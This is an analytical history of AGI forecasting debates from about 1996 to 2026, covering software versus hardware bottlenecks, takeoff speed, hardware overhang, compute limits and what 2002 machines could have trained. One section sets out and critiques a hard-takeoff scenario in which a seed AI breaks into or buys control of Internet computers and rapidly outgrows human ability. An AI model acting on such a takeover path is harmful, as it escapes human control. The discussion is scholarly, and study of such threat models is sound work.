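1. Software senses, which he called probes, pick out features from images, sounds or other data. The system controls where they look and in how much detail.
2. The system compares each new pattern with the patterns it has stored. If the new one is close enough to an old one, it shifts the old one slightly towards it. Otherwise it stores the new pattern separately, and it later deletes patterns that turn out not to matter.
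3. It links patterns that occur together or in sequence. Recognising one then makes the linked ones easier to recognise.
4. It learns by trial, or from a teacher, which actions to take when it meets a pattern. Some of these actions adjust the system itself, for example how fast it learns.

Most of these techniques already existed. Voss said the key innovation was choosing them and fitting them together. He planned to test the system in a simulated two-dimensional world, where it would watch a building for intruders, learn the names of at least a hundred objects and explore a maze. Other programs had already done all of these things, but Voss wanted one program to learn them all without task-specific code.

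The prototype ran on an ordinary 2-gigahertz computer with 512 megabytes of memory. It could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features. If the program has to compare each new pattern with everything it has stored, a store a thousand times as large would slow it from about four patterns a second to one every four minutes. Voss had considered scaling only in theory. He expected a human-level system to need "very substantial resources", so he didn't think a desktop was enough for one.

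Voss's list of parts came from thinking about what intelligence requires, which is a reasonable way to find necessary parts but can't show that the list is complete. He admitted that leaving out further functions for language and abstract thought was controversial. Nobody could test whether those functions were needed without first building the animal-level system and then trying to extend it.

Goertzel's system, Novamente, was the closest to Voss's in its aims. Voss described it in a section he wrote with Shane Legg. Novamente also had a network in which activity spread from one item to related ones, but it added a second layer of explicit statements about logical, causal, spatial and temporal relations, and used rules to reason with them.

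Voss and Legg thought this second layer would bring back the old problems of AI. The programmers had to write the rules of reasoning, so the rules might mean something to the programmers but have no connection to anything the system had experienced. The rules might also fail in situations nobody had foreseen. Voss's system avoided these problems by learning everything from its surroundings. But a system that starts with rules for cause and effect can use them at once, whereas Voss's had to learn from patterns in a small simulated world that one thing causes another. Voss had left that stage for later.

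Voss blamed the lack of AGI on how few people were trying to build it. He estimated that 80% of the people in AI didn't believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% thought human-level AI was impossible or very far off. Of those who remained, 80% worked on narrow projects anyway, and 80% of those who didn't had a poor theory. That leaves one researcher in 625. Voss called the figures a caricature with more than a grain of truth in it.

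### Five levels

Yudkowsky thought that looking for one key idea was the main reason AI had failed. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his chapter for the same book, he called this "physics envy". Physicists hope to find a few equations that underlie many different events. In AI, he wrote, everyone already knows that ones and zeroes are at the bottom, but knowing this is about as helpful as quantum electrodynamics is to somebody building a bicycle.

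A year later Rogers used vehicles to argue the opposite. Both comparisons are fair, because they refer to different kinds of physics. Mechanics helps a great deal in designing a bicycle, while quantum electrodynamics doesn't help at all. The answer depends on whether intelligence has its own equivalent of mechanics, a theory general enough to cover every case and specific enough to build from, and neither comparison gives evidence either way.

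Yudkowsky also argued from evolution, which adds new organs to old ones and has no preference for simple or general designs. The human cortex has 52 distinct areas on each side. These parts also depend on each other, and Yudkowsky expected a mind without one of its main parts to fail as completely as a person without a heart.

His own theory had five levels, each built from the one below. He illustrated it by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb.

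| Level | What it does | With the light bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Ordinary programming, which does the job of nerve cells | The data and procedures that hold the picture |
| Sensory modalities | Detect features such as edges, and can also produce them as mental images | The picture of a bulb |
| Concepts | Categories learned from experience, which can be applied to an image | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
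| Thoughts | Concepts combined in a structured way, as in a sentence | "A triangular light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict or plan | Working out how to make one |

When Yudkowsky imagined a triangular light bulb, he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. His mind had picked out shape, rather than colour or line width, as the relevant part of "triangular". It had noticed that a triangle is flat and a bulb is not, and had replaced the triangle with a pyramid. It had then noticed that a glass pyramid would have sharp edges, and had smoothed them. All of this took less than a second, and neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so there was no time for a long chain of reasoning.

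Many AI programs stored "light bulb" as a bare label, linked to other labels such as "glass". Yudkowsky thought that this left out the levels where most of the processing happens, and he illustrated the effect with an invented story. In the story, researchers want a computer to add but have no idea how addition works, so they store every sum as a separate fact. Covering every pair of 32-bit numbers takes 18 billion billion entries. The researchers start Internet projects to collect the facts, philosophers debate what "thirty-seven" really means, and hopeful futurists say that Artificial Addition has failed only for lack of computing power.

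At four bytes per entry, the table would fill the memory of about seven million Earth Simulators. A circuit that adds the same two numbers needs a few hundred simple switches. So a missing idea can look like a shortage of hardware, even to competent people. Yudkowsky admitted that the story was unfair, because it can't show that real AI researchers were making this mistake. Addition also has a short method, and he could not assume that everything does.

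He had a good explanation for why the field kept returning to the same few methods, such as search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms. A programmer can use any of them alone, without first building a memory or a sense of sight. He thought these methods could learn many things without ever amounting to a mind. But he allowed that neural networks and simulated evolution could learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". In other words, small changes must lead gradually to better results, and the computer must be fast enough to make many of them. A large increase in computing power could therefore let these methods learn many more problems, as later happened with neural networks.

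A theory with many necessary parts is also hard to test. If researchers have an 80% chance of getting each of five levels right, they have only a 33% chance of getting all five right, and if their program fails, they can't tell from the failure which level to fix. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that a crude first version, with simplified forms of the right parts, might work as a "complete but imbecilic mind" and help its makers build the rest, though the chapter doesn't include such a program.

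### Were the big ideas already found?

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued in September 1998 about whether progress in AI came from a few large ideas or from many small ones. Hanson objected that if a few large ideas were enough, someone could write them on one page, and "anyone who read and understood that page" would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Since this was far from true, he concluded that most of the skill must lie in small insights that take years to collect.

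Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but still takes years to understand. He then wrote down five large ideas from AI, each in a line or two. One was neural networks, which learn a pattern through many small adjustable elements, without a programmer spelling it out. Another came from EURISKO, a program the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for improving heuristics, so it could change its own methods.

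The reply answers Hanson's test but also supports part of his point, because the two sentences about relativity are useful only to someone who already knows a great deal of physics. Yudkowsky agreed that science consists mostly of small insights, but insisted that the few large ones matter as much. He cited new work by the biologist Allen Orr, who had found that evolution adapts through a few large mutations and many small ones, with sizes that follow an exponential curve. In such a distribution, the largest tenth of the changes produces about a third of the total effect. Nobody had shown that ideas in AI follow the same curve, but if they do, both men were partly right.

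Hanson also pointed out that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the ideas that bring large gains, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. So he started Cyc, a project in which people write down common sense, one fact at a time, in a form a computer can use.

Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He argued that Lenat had succeeded with one large idea and then failed with many small ones in Cyc, which had missed all its major goals. In a chapter four years later, Yudkowsky was still annoyed that almost nobody, apparently not even Lenat, had reused EURISKO's methods. He blamed the field for treating each new program as a theory to accept or reject. He acknowledged that EURISKO's results were controversial and perhaps a little exaggerated.

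Lenat did not change his mind. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk at Microsoft, he described computers as "fine idiot savants" that lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people share. The number of facts alone was not a serious obstacle. Someone who enters one fact a minute can enter ten million in about eighty working years, so a team of twenty would need four. At a hundred bytes each, the facts would take up one gigabyte. An ordinary hard disk of 2002 held many times that, so anyone who agreed with Lenat had no reason to wait for computers with more storage.

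Other AGI designers thought the facts would be useless without something to understand them. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every word in such a database with a random code. He argued that nobody could then work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair", so the meaning must have been in the readers' heads. This is a little too strong, because a large enough network of facts does limit what each code could mean. Voss and Legg objected on more practical grounds that Cyc had no good way to learn by itself, so people would always have more facts to type in.

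### Minsky and the ten fads

When 2001 arrived, journalists asked why there was no HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stix (2001) borrowed HAL's answer in the Scientific American article *2001: A Scorecard*, writing "I'm afraid we can't do that". Marvin Minsky, who had advised on the film, blamed his own profession.

*Machines Must Use Their Common Sense* (Featherly, 2001) reported that Minsky was trying to hold a small conference on common-sense reasoning but could not find twenty people to invite. Minsky thought that researchers found common sense too hard and turned to methods that might let them avoid working out how it functions. Some hoped that a "baby learning machine" would get smarter if they exposed it to enough. Others trusted genetic algorithms or mathematical logic. "There are about 10 fads", Minsky said, "and the fads have eaten up everybody." In a PBS interview,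 *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he called it a disease to believe in "one magic way" to make a machine smart.

Minsky argued in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* that someone who understands a thing in only one way hardly understands it, because they have nothing to fall back on when that way fails. He therefore wanted programs to represent the same thing in several forms and switch between them when they get stuck. *The Open Mind Common Sense Project*, which describes an effort to collect everyday facts from volunteers on the web, also calls for many specialised methods of reasoning, along with millions of pieces of knowledge for them to work on. Lenat's project supplied mainly the knowledge.

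In May 2003 Minsky set out his reasons in a Usenet discussion, *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003). He thought that each fad lacked something in particular:

- Baby machines started with poor methods of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat", he wrote, whereas a human infant is born with the means to think about why it succeeded or failed.
- Neural networks and evolved programs could not examine what they had done and change their approach.
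- Logic was too precise for reasoning by analogy, which he thought was at the heart of human thinking.
- Small robots never got beyond simple tasks, and students wasted years on their faulty joints.

Minsky praised Lenat as the only major researcher to work intensively on representing common sense, but said that Cyc still could not compete with a child of two or three.

Minsky's criticism of baby machines has held up poorly. Developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the resulting language models picked up a great deal of common sense. This is very close to the plan he was mocking. Nobody had to type in the facts or write a separate method for each kind of reasoning. Minsky was closer to right about the value of reflection, since models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning and check it. But they learned to do that through training as well.

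Minsky's forecast was too broad to be useful. He told Featherly that machines would start to think in "between three and 300 years", depending on how hard the problem was and how many people worked on it. He thought they might do a considerable amount of common-sense reasoning within ten to fifteen years, after which "things might take off".

### Does software improve at all?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that anyone could write the software, whether it needed one idea or many. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that a cheap computer might be a million times faster in about thirty years, assuming speed doubled every eighteen months. But he said software hardly got better as computers got faster, and called this the "Great Shame" of computer science. He even saw a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs become slower and more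 bloated until they use up whatever the hardware provides.

He gave his own laptop as an example. Ten years earlier, indexing his files had taken about an hour. His new laptop was much faster and had far more storage, but the same job now ran overnight.

If computer speed and the number of files had both grown a hundredfold in those ten years, a program whose work is proportional to the number of files would still take an hour. A program that compares every file with every other would have 10,000 times as much work and would take a hundred hours. Lanier's overnight run falls between the two. He also blamed the hard disk, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read it.

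He also gave causes unrelated to arithmetic. He wrote that software is "brittle", meaning that one small error can stop all of it, that large programs contain old code nobody dares to replace, and that hurried programmers leave problems for their successors. He granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome all these problems without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

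Lanier also argued against self-improving AI. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network that would grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that, in every case he knew of, things that change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. People are a problem for this argument, because they have changed how they live enormously in a few thousand years with hardly any change in their genes.

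Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge. He wrote that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By the time of his reply, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. This comparison shows that the products improved a great deal, but not how much of the improvement came from software. The new program also ran on a far faster computer, and would have been useless on the machines of 1985.

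His estimate for software alone was much more modest. He thought that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing that a dollar could buy doubled every year. He based this on his forty years of experience. Three or four people in his company could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If we take this as a drop from 144 person-months (twelve people for twelve months) to about ten (three and a half people for three months), productivity rose fourteenfold, or doubled every six and a half years. That is close to his estimate, but one manager's memory of different projects is weak evidence for a general rate.

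Kurzweil's six-year figure also supports much of Lanier's complaint. At Kurzweil's rates, hardware becomes a billion times better over thirty years, while programmers become 32 times more productive. If Rogers was right, faster programming would make little difference, because one person with the right principle could write the program. But it would matter a great deal if AGI needed hundreds of separate parts.

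Kurzweil expected many parts rather than one simple algorithm. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he wrote that few people still doubted the hardware would come, and that the remaining doubts were about software. He proposed copying the brain, which he described as hundreds of regions that each work differently. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled about fifteen regions involved in hearing, and the resulting program did about as well as people on hearing tests and could pick out one voice from background noise. Kurzweil thought a detailed model of the whole brain within 25 years was a conservative forecast.

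If there are 300 such regions, going from fifteen to all of them takes a little over four doublings. At six years per doubling, that is 26 years, close to his forecast. But hearing was unusually convenient to start with, because researchers can play a sound and know exactly what went in. They have no comparably simple way to know the input to the regions that handle language and planning.

Kurzweil also thought the brain's design could be described briefly. He estimated that the genome, with its repetitions removed, specifies the brain in about 12 megabytes, less than half of Clark's 30 megabytes. That is equivalent to about 300,000 lines of code, which a company could write if it knew what to write. Curt Adams's objection to Clark also applies here. The language models of the 2020s arrived before Kurzweil's model of the brain, and their developers did not copy the brain's regions one by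 one.

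## Why did the answer matter for forecasts and for safety?

Anyone could estimate when AGI would arrive from a graph of chip prices if it only required faster computers, but not if it still required a new idea. In that case, the first AGI would also start out in a world full of computers it could use, and people on the lists disagreed about what would happen next.

### An argument for a hard takeoff

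In May 2001 Spike Jones, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked whether the world's computers would be too weak for anything but a slow Singularity if somebody created a seed AI that year. The Singularity was the subscribers' name for the point at which minds beyond the human level start to change the world faster than people can follow. Yudkowsky replied that there was "enough computing power on the Internet right now", which Leitl and others called "poorly defended" computing power. Yudkowsky said the AI could work out how proteins fold, order custom DNA by courier, and have molecular nanotechnology in three or four days.

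People on the lists called such an event a hard takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within days or weeks. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, had already described one, in which people and software working together would form the first such mind. It would take over all the computers on the Internet within a few hours. Clemmensen thought that the hardware of 1996 probably sufficed and that "the software is the hard part". Together, these posts amount to the following argument:

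1. Existing computers are powerful enough to develop and run a seed AI.
2. Only an insight is missing, and a small group could have it at any time.
3. The seed AI can get control of many more computers over the Internet, by breaking into them or paying for them.
4. It can make good use of computers that are scattered around the world and joined by slow links.
5. Each improvement it makes to its own design helps it find the next one, and the improvements don't run out early.
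6. It therefore rises far above human ability in days or weeks, and no trend in computer prices or speeds gives any warning.

The first premise covers developing an AI as well as running one, so it is a stronger claim than Deering's about the desktop. Yudkowsky himself worried in December 1999, when discussing IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer, that people might be unable to develop a seed AI without bigger hardware. The second premise fails if Lenat or Minsky was right that intelligence needs a great many parts. A project to build them all would probably be large enough for people to notice, and incomplete versions would appear first.

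Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, put numbers on the third. He assumed that a human mind performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and that the Internet had ten billion machines performing 10⁹ each, so the AI would need one machine in every thousand to match one person. He doubted that it could get them, because most machines were behind firewalls. His count of ten billion was also too high, since it exceeded the number of people alive. With half a billion machines, which is closer to the real number, the AI would need one in fifty.

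Bradbury was probably too confident about the firewalls. Two months later the Code Red worm, a simple program that copied itself between web servers, infected about 359,000 of them in less than fourteen hours. At 10⁹ operations a second each, the infected servers together had over three times the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain, but only a twenty-eighth of what Bradbury estimated.

Using the machines was harder than capturing them. Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, called such a network "totally unsuitable" for essentially every plausible AI design. Adding computers speeds up a job only until they spend too much time waiting for each other; after that, each new one slows it down. A message might take a tenth of a second to cross the world, during which a 1-gigahertz processor runs through 100 million cycles. A home computer with a fast modem needed about twenty hours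 to send half a gigabyte. Rogers thought a day's work for a cluster in a basement might take years over the Internet.

Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI could change how it thought, sending out separate pieces of work and collecting the results a minute or an hour later. This would allow a few large, slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones. In a later message he accepted that some thoughts could not be divided this way, because their parts constantly need each other's results. Finney concluded that nobody knew whether a mind could run efficiently on the Internet. He also worried that the AI might need the Internet to become superhuman but have to be superhuman to use it. An AI that was brilliant at programming and poor at everything else might still be able to use it.

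Much of this argument depends on the first premise. If the whole AI fits on one desktop, it can put a separate copy on every machine it captures, and the copies need to exchange only occasional messages. If a mind needs the 56,000 computers that Eder priced, those computers have to work together closely, and Rogers's objection is very strong. The argument is therefore strongest if a desktop was enough, but the brain-based estimates contradict that version of the hardware claim the most.

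Yudkowsky expected software to be the main constraint, so he did not think the outcome depended on the Internet. He thought a program good enough to take off with the whole Internet would need only another month or two of progress to do it on the fastest supercomputer, and a month or two more to do it on its makers' own hardware. But a hundred thousand captured desktops have about 6,000 times the power of a sixteen-desktop cluster, so software would have to become about 6,000 times more efficient in two to four months. Epoch AI has since measured efficiency tripling each year, and at that rate the gain would take about eight years. An AI improving its own code might be much faster than human researchers, but that is the fifth premise, which needs a separate argument.

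Bradbury didn't accept that premise either. People have human-level intelligence and still don't understand their own minds well enough to redesign them. An AI with the power of one person would also have no spare capacity to make altered copies of itself and discard the failures.

### The opposite forecast

Yudkowsky thought the computers were either sufficient for a hard takeoff or so weak that the AI would "hum around" and have no significant effect on society. He called a slow Singularity "silly" and described it as human-level AI staying in the same place for fifty years. But AI can also improve steadily over many years and change society along the way. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vernor Vinge (2005), the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of the Singularity, attributed a "soft takeoff" of this kind to Kurzweil and Moravec. He said that it would take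 years and that people might not even agree on when it began. The language models of the 2020s have so far developed more like a soft takeoff.

If hardware is the bottleneck, one would expect a soft takeoff. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, explained why in a talk in October 2010. The first human-level AI would need nearly all the computing that any researcher could afford, so it would probably run on one of the largest machines in the world. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) gives Google's servers as an example of the scale. The AI's owners would have little computing left to run more copies, and the AI could then grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware. Other people could follow the approach of AGI on graphs like Moravec's and would know which few organisations to watch.

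The difference mattered for safety because a gradual rise gives people time to find and correct mistakes. Vinge saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, which might take less than a hundred hours and give no more warning than an avalanche. It might even begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, in which case any safety work had to be finished before anyone knew that AGI was close.

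Clemmensen also expected a hard takeoff but drew a different conclusion. He thought the new mind would turn out good or bad whatever its makers did. He argued that people should build it as soon as possible, because delay would achieve nothing if the mind was bad and would lead to avoidable deaths if it was good. Yudkowsky also thought delay would mean more deaths, and estimated ten million for a delay of a few months. But this reasoning supports haste only if careful design makes no difference, and Clemmensen gave hardly any argument for that.

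### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. They used "foom" to mean a sudden local rise in one AI's ability. Yudkowsky gave the timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" in a definition that a later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, quotes.

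Hanson disputed the second and fifth premises but did not dispute the hardware. He asked readers to imagine a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and plans to continue in private until it can take over the world. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Engelbart had seen decades ahead, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

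Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools had not done enough to improve the minds that designed them. He had made the same point about feedback in a 1998 exchange with Hanson, who pointed out that people try the easy, large improvements first. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that redesigns itself gets better at designing, so each gain either makes the next one possible or doesn't. He expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks.

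Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, used two equations to express this difference. If a designer of constant ability improves something, its quality grows linearly, y = mt, where m is the rate of improvement and t is time. If the thing improves itself, the rate depends on its present quality, so dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). A reader objected in the comments that the speed can't be known from this equation without an estimate of m, because money in a savings account grows by the same rule.

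*Why AI may not foom*, a later forum post, estimated how fast an AI could improve its own software. It assumed that after 80 years of work by the world's AI researchers, an AI becomes as able as all of them together. At their pace, the AI would add one year's progress to 80 in its first year, a gain of 1.25%, and would double the quality of its software in about 55 years. But the post also assumed that an AI with twice the hardware does research twice as fast. Yudkowsky had allowed for poorer returns, and suggested that 10,000 times the computing power might give only ten times the speed. The table gives the doubling time under both assumptions.

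| Extra hardware | Doubling time if speed grows in proportion | Doubling time if 10,000 times the hardware gives 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 years | 55 years |
| 100 times | 7 months | 18 years |
| 10,000 times | 2 days | 5.5 years |

In this model, only the combination of spare hardware and excellent returns produces a hard takeoff. The table also assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last relative to the AI's ability, and nobody knew whether that was true. Yudkowsky argued that returns on computing were good around the human level, because human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This is suggestive, but he acknowledged that the brain's organisation changed too. People also had culture to build on.

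Neither man persuaded the other. They debated in person in 2011, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) Hanson again cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances.

In 2010 a commenter on a web forum wrote that people at the Singularity Institute seemed to regard AGI as an unsolved mathematics problem that a few people might crack in a basement. The commenter thought it was more like colonising Mars, and would mean fitting together thousands or even millions of narrow programs over a century or two. Somebody replied that engineers can divide a Mars colony into rockets, fuel and life support, but nobody could write such a list for AGI. That objection is fair, though a problem can be huge even if nobody yet knows how to divide it. The commenter found the argument for a hard takeoff fairly obvious and doubted only that AGI was near, so a person could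 accept the fifth premise and still reject the second.

### Hardware overhang

If software takes longer than hardware, spare computing power keeps growing until the software is ready. Vinge anticipated this in his 1993 essay on the Singularity, a copy of which is titled *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He expected the software to need many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was already "substantially more powerful" than the brain.

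This surplus is usually called hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which, by the time somebody has the software for a powerful AI system, enough computing power exists to run many of them. Yudkowsky used the phrase in *Hard Takeoff* in 2008, two years before Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, the paper people often associate with the idea. He didn't define it, so it may be older. He applied it to speed as well as to the number of machines, because a program that used a fast processor well might think far faster than a person.

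Eder's prices show how quickly an overhang can build up. By Eder's estimate, $39.7 million bought enough computing for one human-level AI in March 2002. If prices halved every eighteen months, the same money would buy enough for about a thousand in 2017. Someone who first found the program then could start with a thousand artificial people, or with one that thought much faster if the program could use the extra power that way. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, gave this speed and the ease of copying software as reasons to expect a rapid transition.

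Shulman and Sandberg therefore reached an unexpected conclusion that people who are optimistic about software should expect AGI early, while hardware is still scarce, and so should expect a gradual takeoff. Pessimists should expect AGI to come late and the takeoff to be sudden. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. As evidence that software was the bottleneck, he noted that since 1970 computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, without a comparable gain in AI. He suspected that some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten.

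The conclusion depends on the last insight arriving suddenly. If programs approach human ability step by step, companies will use spare computers to run the earlier versions, and far fewer will be idle when AGI arrives. Modern training complicates the other half of the argument, because even AGI that arrives as soon as anyone can afford to train it may come with an overhang. Suppose that an AI needs as much computing to learn as a person does in 32 years, and that its developers want to train it in four months. They need a machine 96 times as powerful as one brain, and they can use it to run 96 copies as soon as training ends.

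### Limits on chips and training runs

Governments could limit the chips that people may make or buy, or the amount of computing in a single training run. Either limit would hold back AGI only if developers needed more computing than it allowed. If Deering had been right, strict control of every supercomputer in 2002 would not have stopped someone with a few desktops and the right program from building AGI.

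Slower progress in chips could still be useful if the missing piece is an insight, because it would reduce the overhang without delaying the insight much. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law for this reason, but asked who would want to. A limit on training runs alone could increase the overhang. If chips kept getting cheaper while the limit was in force, developers would have far more computing power when it ended.

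*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post from about 2023, defends strict hardware limits and tries to work out where to set them. It rates a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, as almost certainly safe, since even a vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit. It rates a Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer capable of 160 million FLOP/s, as probably safe, because programmers have had that much power for decades without producing AGI. It rates IBM's 2011 Watson as probably dangerous at 80 trillion FLOP/s; the Earth Simulator was about half as fast. The desktop of 2002 falls in the wide gap between the Cray-1 and Watson, for which the post gives no firm answer.

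People can also link small computers together, so the post recommends setting the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level thought to be dangerous. If that level is Watson's computing power, the limit would be at most 80 billion FLOP/s. The post puts a single gaming graphics card of the early 2020s at 73 trillion FLOP/s, about 900 times that figure. It therefore proposes to stop making powerful chips and to remove those already in use. According to the post, stopping production would be easier because chip factories need rare, specialised equipment, while removing existing chips might create a black market.

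The post also reports two opinions of Yudkowsky's that seem to conflict. He guessed that a human programmer could in principle fit human-level AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but he also wanted governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips and keep lowering the permitted size. The two are consistent if developing AGI takes far more computing power than running it. Developers who don't know how to write the compact program have to train a large one instead, and a limit on cluster size can stop them until they learn how to write the compact one.

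The limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in John Crox's 2025 review, a thousandfold safety margin lasts a little over six years, and a regulator who wanted to keep it would have to cut the permitted amount of computing by two-thirds every year. But AI researchers also use a lot of computing to find and test better algorithms, as Leitl had expected, so a limit that covered their experiments as well as the final training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

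## What could the machines of 2002 have done with the methods of 2026?

The people on the lists could base their estimates only on the brain. Language models now do much of the intellectual work they were arguing about, and developers can count the operations needed to train and run a model. Dividing those counts by the speed of a 2002 machine gives the time that machine would have needed.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out how to change the parameter. Using the finished model, which is called inference, takes only the 2 for prediction.

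### Training on the Earth Simulator

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was one of the first programs to write whole paragraphs of fluent English. It had 1.6 billion parameters. OpenAI did not say how much text it processed in training, but Gundlach's *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* cites an estimate of 100 billion tokens by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training would have required about 10²¹ FLOP. This would have taken the Earth Simulator about 321 days at the 36 trillion FLOP/s it reached on the Linpack test.

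The pseudonymous blogger dynomight also settled on 10²¹ FLOP after comparing four estimates, which ran from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹. Across that range, the Earth Simulator would have needed between two months and 2.2 years to train GPT-2. The true figure may be nearer the upper end. Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, said OpenAI had used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. By Gundlach's figures, Google rented out a device capable of 420 trillion FLOP/s for that price, so 32 of them could have done up to 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 168 hours. If OpenAI got a third of their peak speed, training GPT-2 took 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

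Programmers have since found ways to train a model as good as GPT-2 with much less computation. Karpathy's nanochat project publicly tracks the shortest time this takes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to beat GPT-2's average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the first record, which took 3.04 hours in January 2026. That run used about 8.8 billion tokens, in 16,704 steps of 524,288 tokens each.

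By 9 March the record was down to 1.80 hours. The model had the same number of layers but was trained on 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 12. Assuming that the model's size hadn't changed, this cut the computing by a little over a quarter, to about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Nanochat*, an unofficial guide to the code by programmerraja, reports a further cut to 1.65 hours on 14 March. So 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is a reasonable round figure for the 2026 recipe, about a thirtieth of what GPT-2 took.

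| Training run | Computing | Earth Simulator at 36 trillion FLOP/s | At 10 trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 level, recipe of March 2026 | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 days | 5 weeks |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 10²¹ FLOP | 0.9 years | 3 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 280 years | 1,000 years |
| A recent large model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 88,000 years | 320,000 years |

The figures in the last column are for programs that reach only a quarter of the machine's peak speed. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes the same share for a supercomputer of 2012. The Earth Simulator might have done better, because training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which suited its processors as well as Linpack did. It also had enough memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have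 fitted into less than a third of the machine's 10,000 gigabytes.

So with the right program, the fastest computer of 2002 could have produced a model at the level of GPT-2 between climate simulations. Rogers could have judged the result by the number of bits it needed per letter of text, a measure he never reported. The January model needed 0.75 bits per byte (a byte is about one letter in English), far fewer than the best compression programs of 2003 and within the range of Shannon's human guessers. This comparison is rough because the texts were different. The model was still nothing like a human mind, and in *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) compares talking to it with talking to a "kindergartener".

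### Training on cheaper machines

One $1,000 desktop could do at most 8 billion FLOP/s on short numbers, and would have needed 119 years for the same recipe. A cluster of sixteen would have needed more than seven years.

Eder's imaginary $39.7 million cluster had 100 trillion FLOP/s and could in theory have finished in three and a half days. But nanochat's larger training steps contain only 512 pieces of text, so more than a hundred of Eder's 56,000 computers would have had to share each piece and exchange results at every layer of the model. Over an office network, the computers would have spent most of their time waiting for those results. Brown had made this objection to Eder at the time.

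A smaller model is within reach of a small group. The smallest GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, and in a separate contest, programmers race to train a model that predicts text as well as Karpathy's copy of it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. When the record stood at 3 minutes, training used 0.73 billion tokens of text, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. At that size, the training takes 6 × 124 million × 0.73 billion, or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

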